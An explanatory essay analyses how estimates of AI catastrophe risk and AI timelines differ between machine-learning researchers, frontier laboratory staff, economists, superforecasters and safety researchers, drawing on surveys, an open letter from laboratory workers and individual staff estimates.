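# How views on AI risk differ by employer, discipline and funding source

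## The groups compared and three explanations for their differences

People who study, build or forecast artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how soon it will match human abilities and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 percent, while his fellow computer scientist Yann LeCun put it below 1 percent. Both men are AI researchers, so people in the same profession can give very different estimates. Since 2022, several research teams have asked people in different jobs and fields the same questions. Their results give some indication of how much estimates depend on employer, discipline or funding source, and some clues as to why.

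### The five groups

Machine-learning researchers study and build systems that learn from data, and they work in both universities and companies. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022, regardless of their employer. They received 2,778 replies, or 15 percent of those with working addresses.

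Frontier laboratory staff work for the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Surveys often use wider categories. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) sampled research and engineering staff at the organisations behind frontier models and at AI start-ups with large investments, and had 27 industry respondents. Most of its analyses merge these 27 with 25 policy researchers from think tanks and similar bodies under the name "AI experts", so those results do not describe laboratory staff alone.

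The same study included 69 economists. Of these, 24 work on AI, 43 on growth and technological change more broadly, and two came from a list of especially prominent economists.

Superforecasters are people with a documented record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, usually on geopolitical questions. Karger and colleagues counted people as superforecasters if they had finished in the top 2 percent in at least one year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, or had a very accurate record on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Most superforecasters have no special knowledge of AI.

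Safety researchers work mainly on reducing severe risks from AI. They may work for a laboratory, a university or a nonprofit, and philanthropy funds many of those outside companies. Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, is a major funder.

### Employer, discipline and funding source

These five labels classify people in different ways. "Economist" refers to a discipline, "laboratory staff" to an employer, and "superforecaster" to a track record that someone in any job could have. A safety researcher at Anthropic is also on the staff of a frontier laboratory and may well have published at the conferences from which Grace and colleagues drew their sample, so the same person could appear under a different label in each of three surveys.

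Joe Carlsmith's career shows that a person's employer and funding source can change while their discipline stays the same. He has a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford, worked on existential risk from AI as a senior advisor at Coefficient Giving, and now works at Anthropic on the constitution for its model Claude, according to Forethought's short online profile, *Joe Carlsmith*. Carlsmith (2025) announced the move in early November 2025 in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. A survey would have grouped him with the philanthropic funders that October and with the laboratories in December.

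Questionnaires can hide the overlap between groups. Field asked 111 respondents what best described their current work, and offered academic research, industry work and AI safety as separate answers. A safety researcher at a university fits two of them. Most of the safety researchers in his sample had come through the fellowship programme that funded the survey, so their answers may reflect that programme as much as the profession.

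Open Philanthropy paid for the surveys by Grace and colleagues and by Karger and colleagues. This funding is separate from the respondents' own pay, but a funder with a known interest in AI risk may affect which questions researchers ask and who agrees to answer them.

### Catastrophe estimates and timelines

A catastrophe estimate is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably severe outcome. It is hard to interpret without knowing the question's wording and time limit. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. They asked others for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more probable,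 yet the median answer was 5 percent for the first question and 10 percent for the second. A third group, asked only about the next 100 years, also gave a median of 5 percent.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, used a stricter definition in its 2023 project *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction by 2100, or a collapse beginning before 2100 that keeps either world output below $1 trillion a year or the human population below one million for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people live comfortably but have permanently lost control to machines would not meet this definition, though it would plausibly count as a catastrophe in the survey of AI authors.

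A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, and the date can depend heavily on the level chosen. In a survey by Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. They defined HLMI as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Other respondents were asked about the full automation of labour, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2116. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so the two milestones should be close together, and Grace and colleagues do not know what accounts for the gap of about 70 years. Someone who compares one group's date for HLMI with another group's date for a different milestone could easily mistake this kind of gap for a difference of opinion.

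The institute's project gives a reason to treat short timelines and high catastrophe estimates as separate attitudes. Its organisers assembled 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The project defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms humans at cognitive work in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance of such AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. But their final estimates of existential catastrophe by the same year differed more than a hundredfold, at 0.12 percent and 20 percent respectively. The groups also disagreed about when AI would go far beyond human abilities, so timelines were still relevant.

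### Medians, means and the spread inside a group

The median is the middle answer when the answers are ranked, and the mean is their average. For catastrophe estimates, the two are often far apart. On the question about future AI advances without a time limit, Grace and colleagues found a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. At least half of the respondents gave 5 percent or less, but a minority gave very high figures that raised the mean. The median is the better guide to a typical member of the group, while the mean reflects how many members are extremely worried, which may matter just as much. Comparing one group's median with another's mean would show a difference even if both groups had given identical answers.

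Neither figure shows how much people within a group disagree, as an invented example with two groups of three people illustrates.

| Group | Catastrophe estimates (percent) | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 5, 30 | 5 | 12 |
| Y | 3, 9, 36 | 9 | 16 |

Group Y looks more worried on both measures, and its median is almost twice as high. Splitting the variance of the answers into a part between the groups and a part within them shows how much group membership matters. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, which is 14 for all six answers. The squared distances are 169, 81, 256, 121, 25 and 484, which add up to 1,136, and dividing by six gives a total variance of 189.3. If every person had answered with their own group's mean, 12 or 16, each answer would be 2 points from 14 and the variance would be 4. This is the between-group part. The remaining 185.3 is disagreement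 within the groups. Group membership therefore accounts for about 2 percent of the total variance, so knowing only that a respondent belonged to group Y would tell you very little about their answer.

The averages alone are not enough to show this. If group X had answered 11, 12 and 13 percent and group Y 15, 16 and 17, the means would still be 12 and 16, but group membership would account for about 86 percent of the variance. The choice of scale also matters somewhat. Variance in percentage points gives most weight to the high answers and treats 0.1 percent and 1 percent as nearly the same. Taking logarithms first, which compares answers by ratio rather than by difference, raises the share explained by membership in the original example from 2 to about 6 percent.

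Real comparisons fall at both ends of this range. The two sides in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* held very different views, but the organisers had picked them for that reason. Karger and colleagues found that the differences between their groups were small relative to the disagreement within them. When most of the disagreement is within groups, an explanation that treats all members of a group alike cannot explain much of it. Pay or knowledge might still explain some of it, since both also vary among people with the same employer.

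### Incentives, knowledge and selection

The incentive explanation is that pay, career prospects or funding change what people believe or what they say. If it is right, a person's views or statements should shift when their job or pay changes, and those of similar people whose job and pay stay the same should not shift in the same way. An anonymous survey should help distinguish changed beliefs from changed statements, because someone who only speaks more carefully after joining a company should still give their old estimate of the risk, while someone whose beliefs have changed will give the new one.

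Financial incentives could bias estimates of AI risk in either direction. A person with shares in an AI company has a financial reason to think its products are safe, but perhaps also a reason to think that very powerful products are close, which would mean a lower catastrophe estimate and a shorter timeline. A safety researcher on a philanthropic grant has a reason to keep the catastrophe estimate high. Carlsmith wrote that he would try to remain financially comfortable with leaving Anthropic and with its equity losing value, but acknowledged "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". This is good evidence that the incentive exists and that he takes it seriously. Judging whether it has changed his estimates would require comparing those from before and after he joined the company.

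The knowledge explanation is that the gap comes from differences in information or forecasting skill. If so, sharing information should narrow the gap, and the better-informed group's forecasts should prove more accurate once outcomes are known. Which group is better informed remains open, because each has relevant expertise. Machine-learning researchers know the technology, economists know how earlier technologies spread, safety researchers know the arguments about loss of control, and superforecasters have practice turning evidence into probabilities.

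The Forecasting Research Institute has tested both implications. In its 2023 project, the two sides spent eight weeks reading and debating. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Shared arguments may not explain even this modest narrowing, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public after GPT-4's release. To test accuracy, the institute scored 38 short-run questions from a 2022 tournament. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well overall, although the experts had given higher probabilities to the AI progress that occurred. Neither result favours a simple version of the knowledge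 explanation, but the results do not rule out knowledge that is hard to pass on in eight weeks or skill that shows only over longer periods.

Selection means that people with different views enter, stay in or leave different jobs, fields and survey samples. Their views differed before they entered, so group averages can diverge without anyone changing their mind. If selection explains the differences, later hires should resemble earlier ones in their views before applying, and people who resign should differ from those who stay. Selection can also affect a small sample. The concerned participants in the 2023 project were referred by staff of Open Philanthropy and members of the effective altruism community, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, so those 11 people cannot be treated as representative of AI specialists in general.

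### Why one survey cannot separate them

Suppose safety researchers give a median estimate of 20 percent for the probability of catastrophe, and company engineers give 5 percent. Perhaps everyone began at 10 percent and their pay shifted the two groups' estimates in opposite directions. Perhaps the safety researchers have read arguments that the engineers have not. Or perhaps people who already believed 20 percent looked for safety jobs. A cross-sectional survey, in which each person answers once, would produce the same two medians in all three cases.

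In a survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median extinction estimate of 9 percent, compared with 5 percent among those who had thought little about them. The first group may have learned something by thinking more. But worried people also have more reason to think about the subject, and Grace and colleagues noted that this selection could produce the association. Incentives could also play a part, since some people think about the subject a great deal because it is their job.

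The causes may also reinforce one another. A student who already worries about AI might read the safety literature, become more worried, and win a grant to work on the problem. The student's new income and colleagues would then make it harder to change their mind. Selection came first in this case, but knowledge and incentives also contributed to the final estimate. The causes can also offset one another. A laboratory might attract people who are unusually worried about AI and then give them financial reasons to worry less, so that their average level of worry ends up close to everyone else's and hides both effects.

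Following the same people over time helps because it shows what they thought before they took a job. But a new employee at a frontier laboratory gets a new salary and access to unreleased models at the same time, and may have applied because their views had already changed. To isolate the effect of pay, a researcher would need people whose income changed while their information did not. Isolating the effect of information would require people who received it by chance rather than by seeking it out.

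## Machine-learning researchers in universities and in companies

Surveys have found almost no difference between machine-learning researchers at universities and those at companies in how likely they think human extinction is, so there is little for pay, knowledge or selection to explain. The two groups differ a little more on at least one policy question, which is what data AI companies should be free to use. Most of the evidence comes from two large surveys, one by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, and the other by University College London (UCL).

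### How the AI Impacts survey works

Katja Grace has led the AI Impacts survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues contacted authors from five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the Journal of Machine Learning Research. The 2022 round covered only NeurIPS and ICML, but adding the other venues did not seem to change the results much.

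Grace and colleagues gave most participants a random subset of the questions, and gave different wordings of the same question to different random groups. These groups should be alike on average, so a large gap between their answers must come from the wording. Such gaps are useful for judging employer differences because they show how far answers can move when the respondents are essentially the same.

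Half of the respondents received three probabilities (10, 50 and 90 percent) and gave the year by which they thought HLMI would be feasible with each probability. The other half received three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave the probability that HLMI would be feasible by each one. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, a gamma cumulative distribution, to each person's three estimates to get that person's probability that HLMI is feasible by any given year. They then averaged the curves, and the average reached 50 percent in 2047.

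That year is not necessarily the date a typical respondent would give, and it does not show how much respondents agree. If ten people were certain that HLMI would arrive by 2035 and nine were certain that it never would, their combined forecast would be a better than even chance of HLMI by 2035.

On average, respondents who filled in years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 17 years ahead, while those who filled in probabilities put it 34 years ahead. Grace and colleagues do not know which question format is more accurate, so they weighted both equally.

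In another question, 2,704 respondents assumed that high-level machine intelligence would exist and divided 100 percent among its possible long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with extinction as the example of an extremely bad outcome. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent and the mean was 9 percent. The direct question about extinction or disempowerment had the same median but a higher mean, 16.2 percent. Dividing the probability among several outcomes may have led some people to assign less to the worst one.

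Many respondents had mixed expectations. About 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these net optimists gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5 percent. Among the net pessimists, 59 percent gave extremely good outcomes a probability of at least 5 percent.

### Differences by employer, region and wording

In the survey, researchers in industry and academia gave the same median estimate of the risk of extinction, 5 percent. Industry researchers considered extremely good outcomes from HLMI slightly more likely, at 12.75 percent compared with 10 percent for academics.

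| Comparison | Quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Industry and academia | Median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% and 5% |
| Industry and academia | Probability of extremely good outcomes from HLMI | 12.75% and 10% |
| "Future AI advances" and "human inability to control" AI as the cause | Median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% and 10% |
| Filling in years and filling in probabilities | Years until an even chance of HLMI | 17 and 34 |
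| Undergraduate education in Asia and in all other regions | Expected arrival of HLMI | 11 years earlier for Asia |
| 2022 and 2023 rounds | Year with an even chance of HLMI | 2060 and 2047 |

The table does not prove that region matters more than employer, because the regional result is a date and the employer results are probabilities. It does show that the survey could detect sizeable differences between groups. The median answer on extinction doubled when the question was worded differently, but it did not differ by employer.

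Equal medians are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. Both medians could have been 5 percent even if 25 percent of academics and 45 percent of industry researchers had answered 10 percent or more. The medians would then not show that a much larger share of industry researchers were seriously worried.

Even a difference of that kind would probably explain little of the overall disagreement. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, compared the answers of 241 language models with those of the 1,321 researchers who answered the general extinction question in 2023. The middle 90 percent of the researchers' answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. Their standard deviation was 23 percentage points, so the total variance, which is the square of that, was about 529.

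Suppose half of these researchers worked in industry and the two groups' means were 5 points apart. Each group's mean would lie 2.5 points from the overall mean, so the between-group variance would be 6.25. Employer would then account for about 1.2 percent of the total variance. A gap of 10 points would account for less than 5 percent. Unequal group sizes would make these shares smaller.

### The round of December 2024

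AI Impacts published its next round in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, describes the results. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023, and it analysed 1,580 responses after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The even-chance date for HLMI moved from 2047 to 2042. The date for the automation of all occupations moved from 2116 to 2098, which was still 56 years after the HLMI date.

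On the general extinction question, the median doubled from 5 to 10 percent, while the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. The doubling probably makes the change look larger than it was. In 2023, between 41 and 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent, depending on the wording. In 2024, with the three wordings combined, the share was 51 percent. When answers cluster at 5 and 10, the median can move from 5 to 10 once slightly more than half of respondents give 10 or more. For the same reason, a future round could easily show a median of 10 percent in industry and 5 percent in academia even if the two groups' answers differed little.

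About 26 percent of the surveyed researchers put the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment at 25 percent or higher. The "industry" researchers in these surveys are not a good proxy for frontier laboratory staff, who are probably underrepresented because their companies publish less and less at these venues.

### Why an open question produces few mentions of extinction

In the UCL survey, people in industry, academia and government, in more than 90 countries, answered the question "What worries you most about AI?" in their own words. Karanam describes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI* how she sorted the answers by hand into about 50 topics. Of 3,718 answers, 3.4 percent mentioned existential risk, ranking it sixteenth. Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse with 9.9 percent, misinformation with 8.8 percent and the effect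 on jobs with 7.1 percent. The share naming existential risk was about the same in academia and in industry.

Karanam sees the result as a corrective to media coverage that presents AI researchers as preoccupied with extinction. That seems right about what most researchers worry about first, but the result doesn't show that they think extinction is very unlikely. A researcher who sees a 5 percent chance of extinction at some unknown date, and is certain that people are spreading deepfakes now, can sensibly name misinformation as the main worry.

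The AI Impacts surveys found both attitudes among researchers. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86 percent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. It ranked highest again in December 2024, at 83 percent. In that round, 46 percent said powerful AI with badly set goals deserved the same level of concern, and the median extinction estimate was 10 percent. The surveys therefore largely agree on what worries researchers most, although their best-known figures suggest otherwise.

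The open format also lowers the figure for any single topic. Respondents have no list to remind them of possibilities, and their answers spread over dozens of topics, so even the most common one reached only about 11 percent. A later survey by the online publication Cybernews offered a short list. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press report, 20.4 percent of 103 researchers chose misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend) as the greatest risk of the next ten years. Human misuse still came first, with 37.9 percent. The Cybernews survey took place about two years after UCL's and had a far smaller sample, so the format may not explain the whole increase.

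Sorting the answers by hand introduces some uncertainty too. Karanam had separate topics for alignment and control (4 percent), advanced AI (2 percent) and disempowerment (1 percent), all of which are close to existential risk. Adding them to the 3.4 percent gives at most a little over 10 percent, since some answers may have fallen under several topics. "Misuse" is harder to interpret because few respondents said what kind they had in mind, and it could be anything from students cheating to terrorists designing a virus.

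The AI Impacts questions may err in the other direction. They mention extinction and require a number, so a respondent who has never considered it may write 5 percent to mean "unlikely". Grace and colleagues acknowledge that wording can have enormous effects, citing a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked. The graduates gave much lower figures when the question included examples of other rare events and their odds. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' quantitative training might reduce this effect, but did not test this on their own sample.

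Neither format therefore reliably measures how concerned researchers are. Asking them to put a number on extinction risk probably overstates how much they think about it, while recording only the worries they raise unprompted probably understates how likely they think it is. Because the two formats have opposite weaknesses, it helps to compare employers on both, and industry and academic researchers had similar results in each.

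### The pace of development

Researchers are much more evenly divided on how fast AI should develop than on whether safety research deserves more priority. In 2023, 70 percent of AI Impacts respondents wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more. Grace and colleagues also asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose a slower rate, 27 percent the current one and 38 percent a faster one. Portfolio reports that by December 2024, slower and faster were tied at 34 percent each, and the share choosing "much slower" had risen from 5 to 9 percent.

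A UCL survey that asked a different question found a similar division. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* reports that four in ten of the survey's 4,260 respondents said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, and 29 percent said it should. Fifty-four percent thought AI had more benefits than risks, while 9 percent thought the reverse. Respondents who believed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds humans at most tasks, was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks.

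More recent reports suggest that researchers have become more cautious. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 7 November 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This is very probably the Cybernews survey, which ran from 1 to 9 October. Playtech reports that 39.2 percent of the Cybernews respondents wanted to slow the development of frontier systems and 15.7 percent wanted to suspend it temporarily, a total of 54.9 percent, while 25.5 percent wanted to keep the current pace.

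The percentages fit 56 out of 102 answers, so that majority would have disappeared if five of the 56 people had chosen differently. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The Cybernews sample was also less selective than AI Impacts' samples, because it included people who had only contributed to preprints (papers without peer review).

The rise from about 34 percent in 2024 to 55 percent in 2026 may reflect a real change, but the two surveys covered different questions. A researcher might want frontier laboratories to slow down and still feel most optimistic about a world in which AI in general advances quickly. Timing may also have contributed, because the Cybernews survey began about a month after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly about extinction. NDTV reports that many of his colleagues and other researchers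 had since voiced similar fears.

Nearly half of the same respondents expected AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long run, and 9.7 percent expected an extremely negative one. Yet 30.4 percent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3 percent found it somewhat plausible. A fair number of these researchers seem to want a slowdown while also expecting a good outcome, much as respondents to the AI Impacts survey combined optimism with substantial estimates of the chance of catastrophe.

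### The MIT study and its experts

A widely reported figure from the MIT AI Risk Initiative superficially resembles the AI Impacts median of 10 percent. According to NDTV, more than 270 experts gave AI a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if there are no further safeguards. The study is evidently *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants typically answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's views between rounds.

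The agreement between the two figures is a coincidence. The MIT study defined catastrophic harm as more than one million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A single very destructive hurricane can cause losses on that scale, which is far short of extinction. The study's five-year limit makes the event less likely than one with no time limit, while the much lower threshold and the assumption of no new safeguards make it more likely. There is no reason to expect these differences to cancel out exactly.

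The study also selected its experts by subject rather than by employer. Participants needed either three substantial research contributions to the field or at least two years in a relevant role. Relevant roles included those at an AI research laboratory, a safety organisation, a government AI agency or a think tank, but a university post counted only if it focused on AI governance or risk. A machine-learning professor could therefore qualify for the AI Impacts survey but not for this one.

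Recruitment probably strengthened the effect. The research team invited 826 people from its own database and on the recommendation of other participants, and 163 of them completed the survey. The other 109 or so respondents seem to have come through professional networks or a public form on which people nominated themselves. People who nominate themselves for a survey about the dangers of AI are likely to be more interested in those dangers than their colleagues are. The 10 percent estimate therefore describes the views of people who work on AI risk and governance, some of them in companies, rather than those of AI researchers in general.

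### Whether employer predicts policy views better

If employment affects opinion, the effect might be largest on questions where the employer has money at stake. One such question in the UCL survey was whether AI companies should be free to train their models on any publicly available data. Tech Brew reports that 25 percent of researchers in industry said yes, compared with 20 percent of the UK public. Academics agreed with the public, and were even more likely to say that companies should need explicit permission from the original creator.

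Industry and academia thus differ on the use of public data in a way that they do not on extinction, and they differ as their interests would lead one to expect. Companies save a great deal of money if they can use public data freely. Academics also have a stake, because they write papers and books that companies want to train on.

But the difference is small. If the academic figure was also about 20 percent and the groups were the same size, employer would account for about 0.4 percent of the variance in answers to this question. Three-quarters of the industry researchers did not choose the option that would suit AI companies best. The gap may be wider on the requirement for explicit permission, where academics went further than the public.

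The gap between AI specialists and everyone else is much larger. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, 56 percent of AI experts and 17 percent of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, as Portfolio reports. In a sample with equal numbers of experts and the public, this gap would account for about 16 percent of the variance in answers, some 40 times as much as employer accounts for on the question of training data. The questions differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Still, it suggests that working in AI, or whatever leads people to do so, is associated with much larger differences in opinion than the choice between a university and a company.

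The UCL result supports a weak version of the idea that employer matters more for researchers' views on policy than for their estimates of catastrophe. It concerns a single question, which is unusually closely tied to company revenue. Trust in AI companies could divide the two groups more sharply, since company researchers would be judging their own employers and colleagues. Opinions about the pace of development are harder to predict from interests alone, because a company researcher might oppose a slowdown that threatens the company's income or welcome one that also binds competitors.

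## Staff of frontier AI laboratories

No one appears to have published a representative survey of frontier laboratory staff on catastrophe or timelines. The available evidence is a few small surveys, an open letter with more than a thousand signatures, and some individual estimates. It shows that some people at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are seriously worried, including both people who build the models and people who study their safety, but it gives little indication of how common that worry is.

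### The nearest thing to a staff survey

A representative survey would invite a random sample from a full staff list and report how many people declined. A frontier laboratory could do this easily, but an outside researcher would struggle without the company's help. Conjecture, a small AI company that does not train frontier models, polled its own staff in April 2023 and published the answers of 23 people from different teams. It took its questions from earlier public surveys, including the AI Impacts question about human inability to control advanced AI, so that readers could compare the results.

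Some surveys include laboratory staff among other respondents. The forecasting study by Karger and colleagues had 27 industry respondents, too few to compare companies. A 2021 survey of safety researchers recorded where they worked but excluded people working to make models more capable.

Anthropic has published small staff polls in its system cards, which describe how a laboratory tested a new model. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, none of 16 staff members thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. This is somewhat relevant to timelines because staff expect automated research to be one way that progress speeds up. But the poll did not cover catastrophe, and it concerned a single model, so a later one could change the answer within months.

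*Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) compares laboratory staff with other groups, though on their support for safety measures and not their views on risk. Of the 92 experts invited from laboratories, universities and civil society, 51 replied, rating their agreement with 50 statements about what laboratories developing AGI should do. Support was very high overall, with 98 percent agreeing that laboratories should test models for dangerous capabilities and let third parties audit them. Laboratory respondents agreed with the statements more strongly, on average, than those from academia or civil society.

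Schuett and colleagues chose people for their expertise in AGI safety and governance, so the laboratory respondents were probably much more favourable to safety measures than the average engineer at the same companies. Agreeing that laboratories should adopt a measure is also easier than accepting a product delay to adopt it. The survey is good evidence that laboratories employed people who strongly supported these measures in 2023, but weak evidence of whether their colleagues did too.

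### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" covers far more laboratory employees than any of these surveys. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) points out that they did not ask any company to slow down immediately. The letter warned of "a real risk" that AI development could outrun people's ability to understand or control it, but gave no probability or date and did not mention extinction.

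The open letter launched on 28 July with 1,134 signatures (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 2026) and later reached 1,324 (Simon Willison's weblog, 2026). Andrew Trask estimated the share of staff who signed at each company by dividing its signature count on the first evening by its number of employees on LinkedIn. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his figures.

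| Company | Signatures | Headcount on LinkedIn | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

The Google figure is the least reliable. *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the signatory list posted by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), includes Google staff outside DeepMind, such as a security executive at Google Cloud. Google's signatories make up about 0.1 percent of the staff of its parent company, Alphabet, which has nearly 200,000 employees according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Most signatories gave their employer only as "Google", so the share of DeepMind staff who signed is unknown. Meta had 62 signatories at launch, and Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

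Anthropic's staff signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's. Perhaps Anthropic employs more people who worry about the speed of AI development. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its co-founders also signed, and it is easier to sign a letter when your boss has. Official approval may matter a lot. In February 2026, more than 40 people at OpenAI and more than 160 at Google signed a letter calling for limits on military AI. The July letter attracted nearly nine times as many signatures at OpenAI, which had endorsed it, but only about a quarter more at Google. This comparison is only suggestive, because the February figures are early counts and the two letters were about different subjects.

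Despite these differences, employer would account for only about 2 percent of the variance in who signed, mainly because at least nine in ten people at each company did not sign. Some of them presumably disagreed with the letter, while others may have missed it, distrusted the US government or avoided public statements on principle. The 4.2 percent is therefore a minimum for the share willing to support this request, not an estimate of the share worried about AI.

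### What the signatories believe

Signing the letter is weak evidence of how likely a person thinks a catastrophe is. Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the letter, argues that its careful wording allowed people to sign without endorsing any particular view of the risk. The 70 public comments in akrolsmir's copy support this, and they vary widely within companies. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, who works in operations there, called building machines smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "an insane and suicidal thing to do".

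OpenAI's signatories were similarly divided. David Clyde, who works on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model), feared every path he could see that lacked a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics, wanted the option of a slowdown but also for the United States to keep its lead. At Google, Danny Sawyer thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good if done carelessly, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to an improvised one. Nate Kratzer of Meta considered good outcomes the most likely, but thought the risk of catastrophe was high enough to take seriously.

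Few of the comments include a timeline. Michael Tontchev, who leads work on a safety evaluation platform at Meta, expected superhuman AI within three to ten years. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that many experts think an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, is plausible within two years, but he gave no probability of his own.

The list of signatories shows that concern extends beyond safety teams to people who build the systems the letter is about. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that models were doing more of the work every month and that a rapid acceleration "might be dangerous for society". Several people in pretraining at OpenAI also signed, as did the head of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product.

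It is much harder to tell whether safety teams signed at a higher rate than other staff. Many signatories gave no job title, and "Member of Technical Staff", the most common title at Anthropic and OpenAI, can describe someone on a safety team or on another team. Calculating the rates would also require the size of each team. Safety staff probably did sign at a higher rate, given their choice of career, but no published figure confirms it. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people, which would further complicate the comparison.

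### Hubinger's estimate and other individual figures

The letter gives no probabilities, but some individual staff have. The best-known estimate came in September 2026 from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team. After his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning, Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, under human control.

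Hubinger is considerably more pessimistic than a typical machine-learning researcher who answered 10 percent when AI Impacts asked about losing control of AI in 2022. Fortune (2026) described his figure as close to the 10 percent that AI Impacts found, but the AI Impacts question had no time limit and also covered permanent disempowerment. Hubinger therefore gave a similar probability to a much narrower event.

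Press reports have also been inconsistent about the time limit. In the summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), the estimate applies to "this decade", which has little more than three years left. The article itself gives the period as the next decade, which runs to 2036.

Hubinger also wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Coxon had made a similar claim about "the people building AI". Both men know many laboratory employees, so their impressions carry some weight. But neither cited a count, and people probably talk about extinction most with colleagues who share their concern. The word "could" also covers a wide range of beliefs, since people who put the risk at 1 percent and people who put it at 50 percent could both agree with Hubinger's sentence.

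Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies whether people can control advanced AI, released video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 percent or more, which he called "ridiculously high", as The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* (2026) reports.

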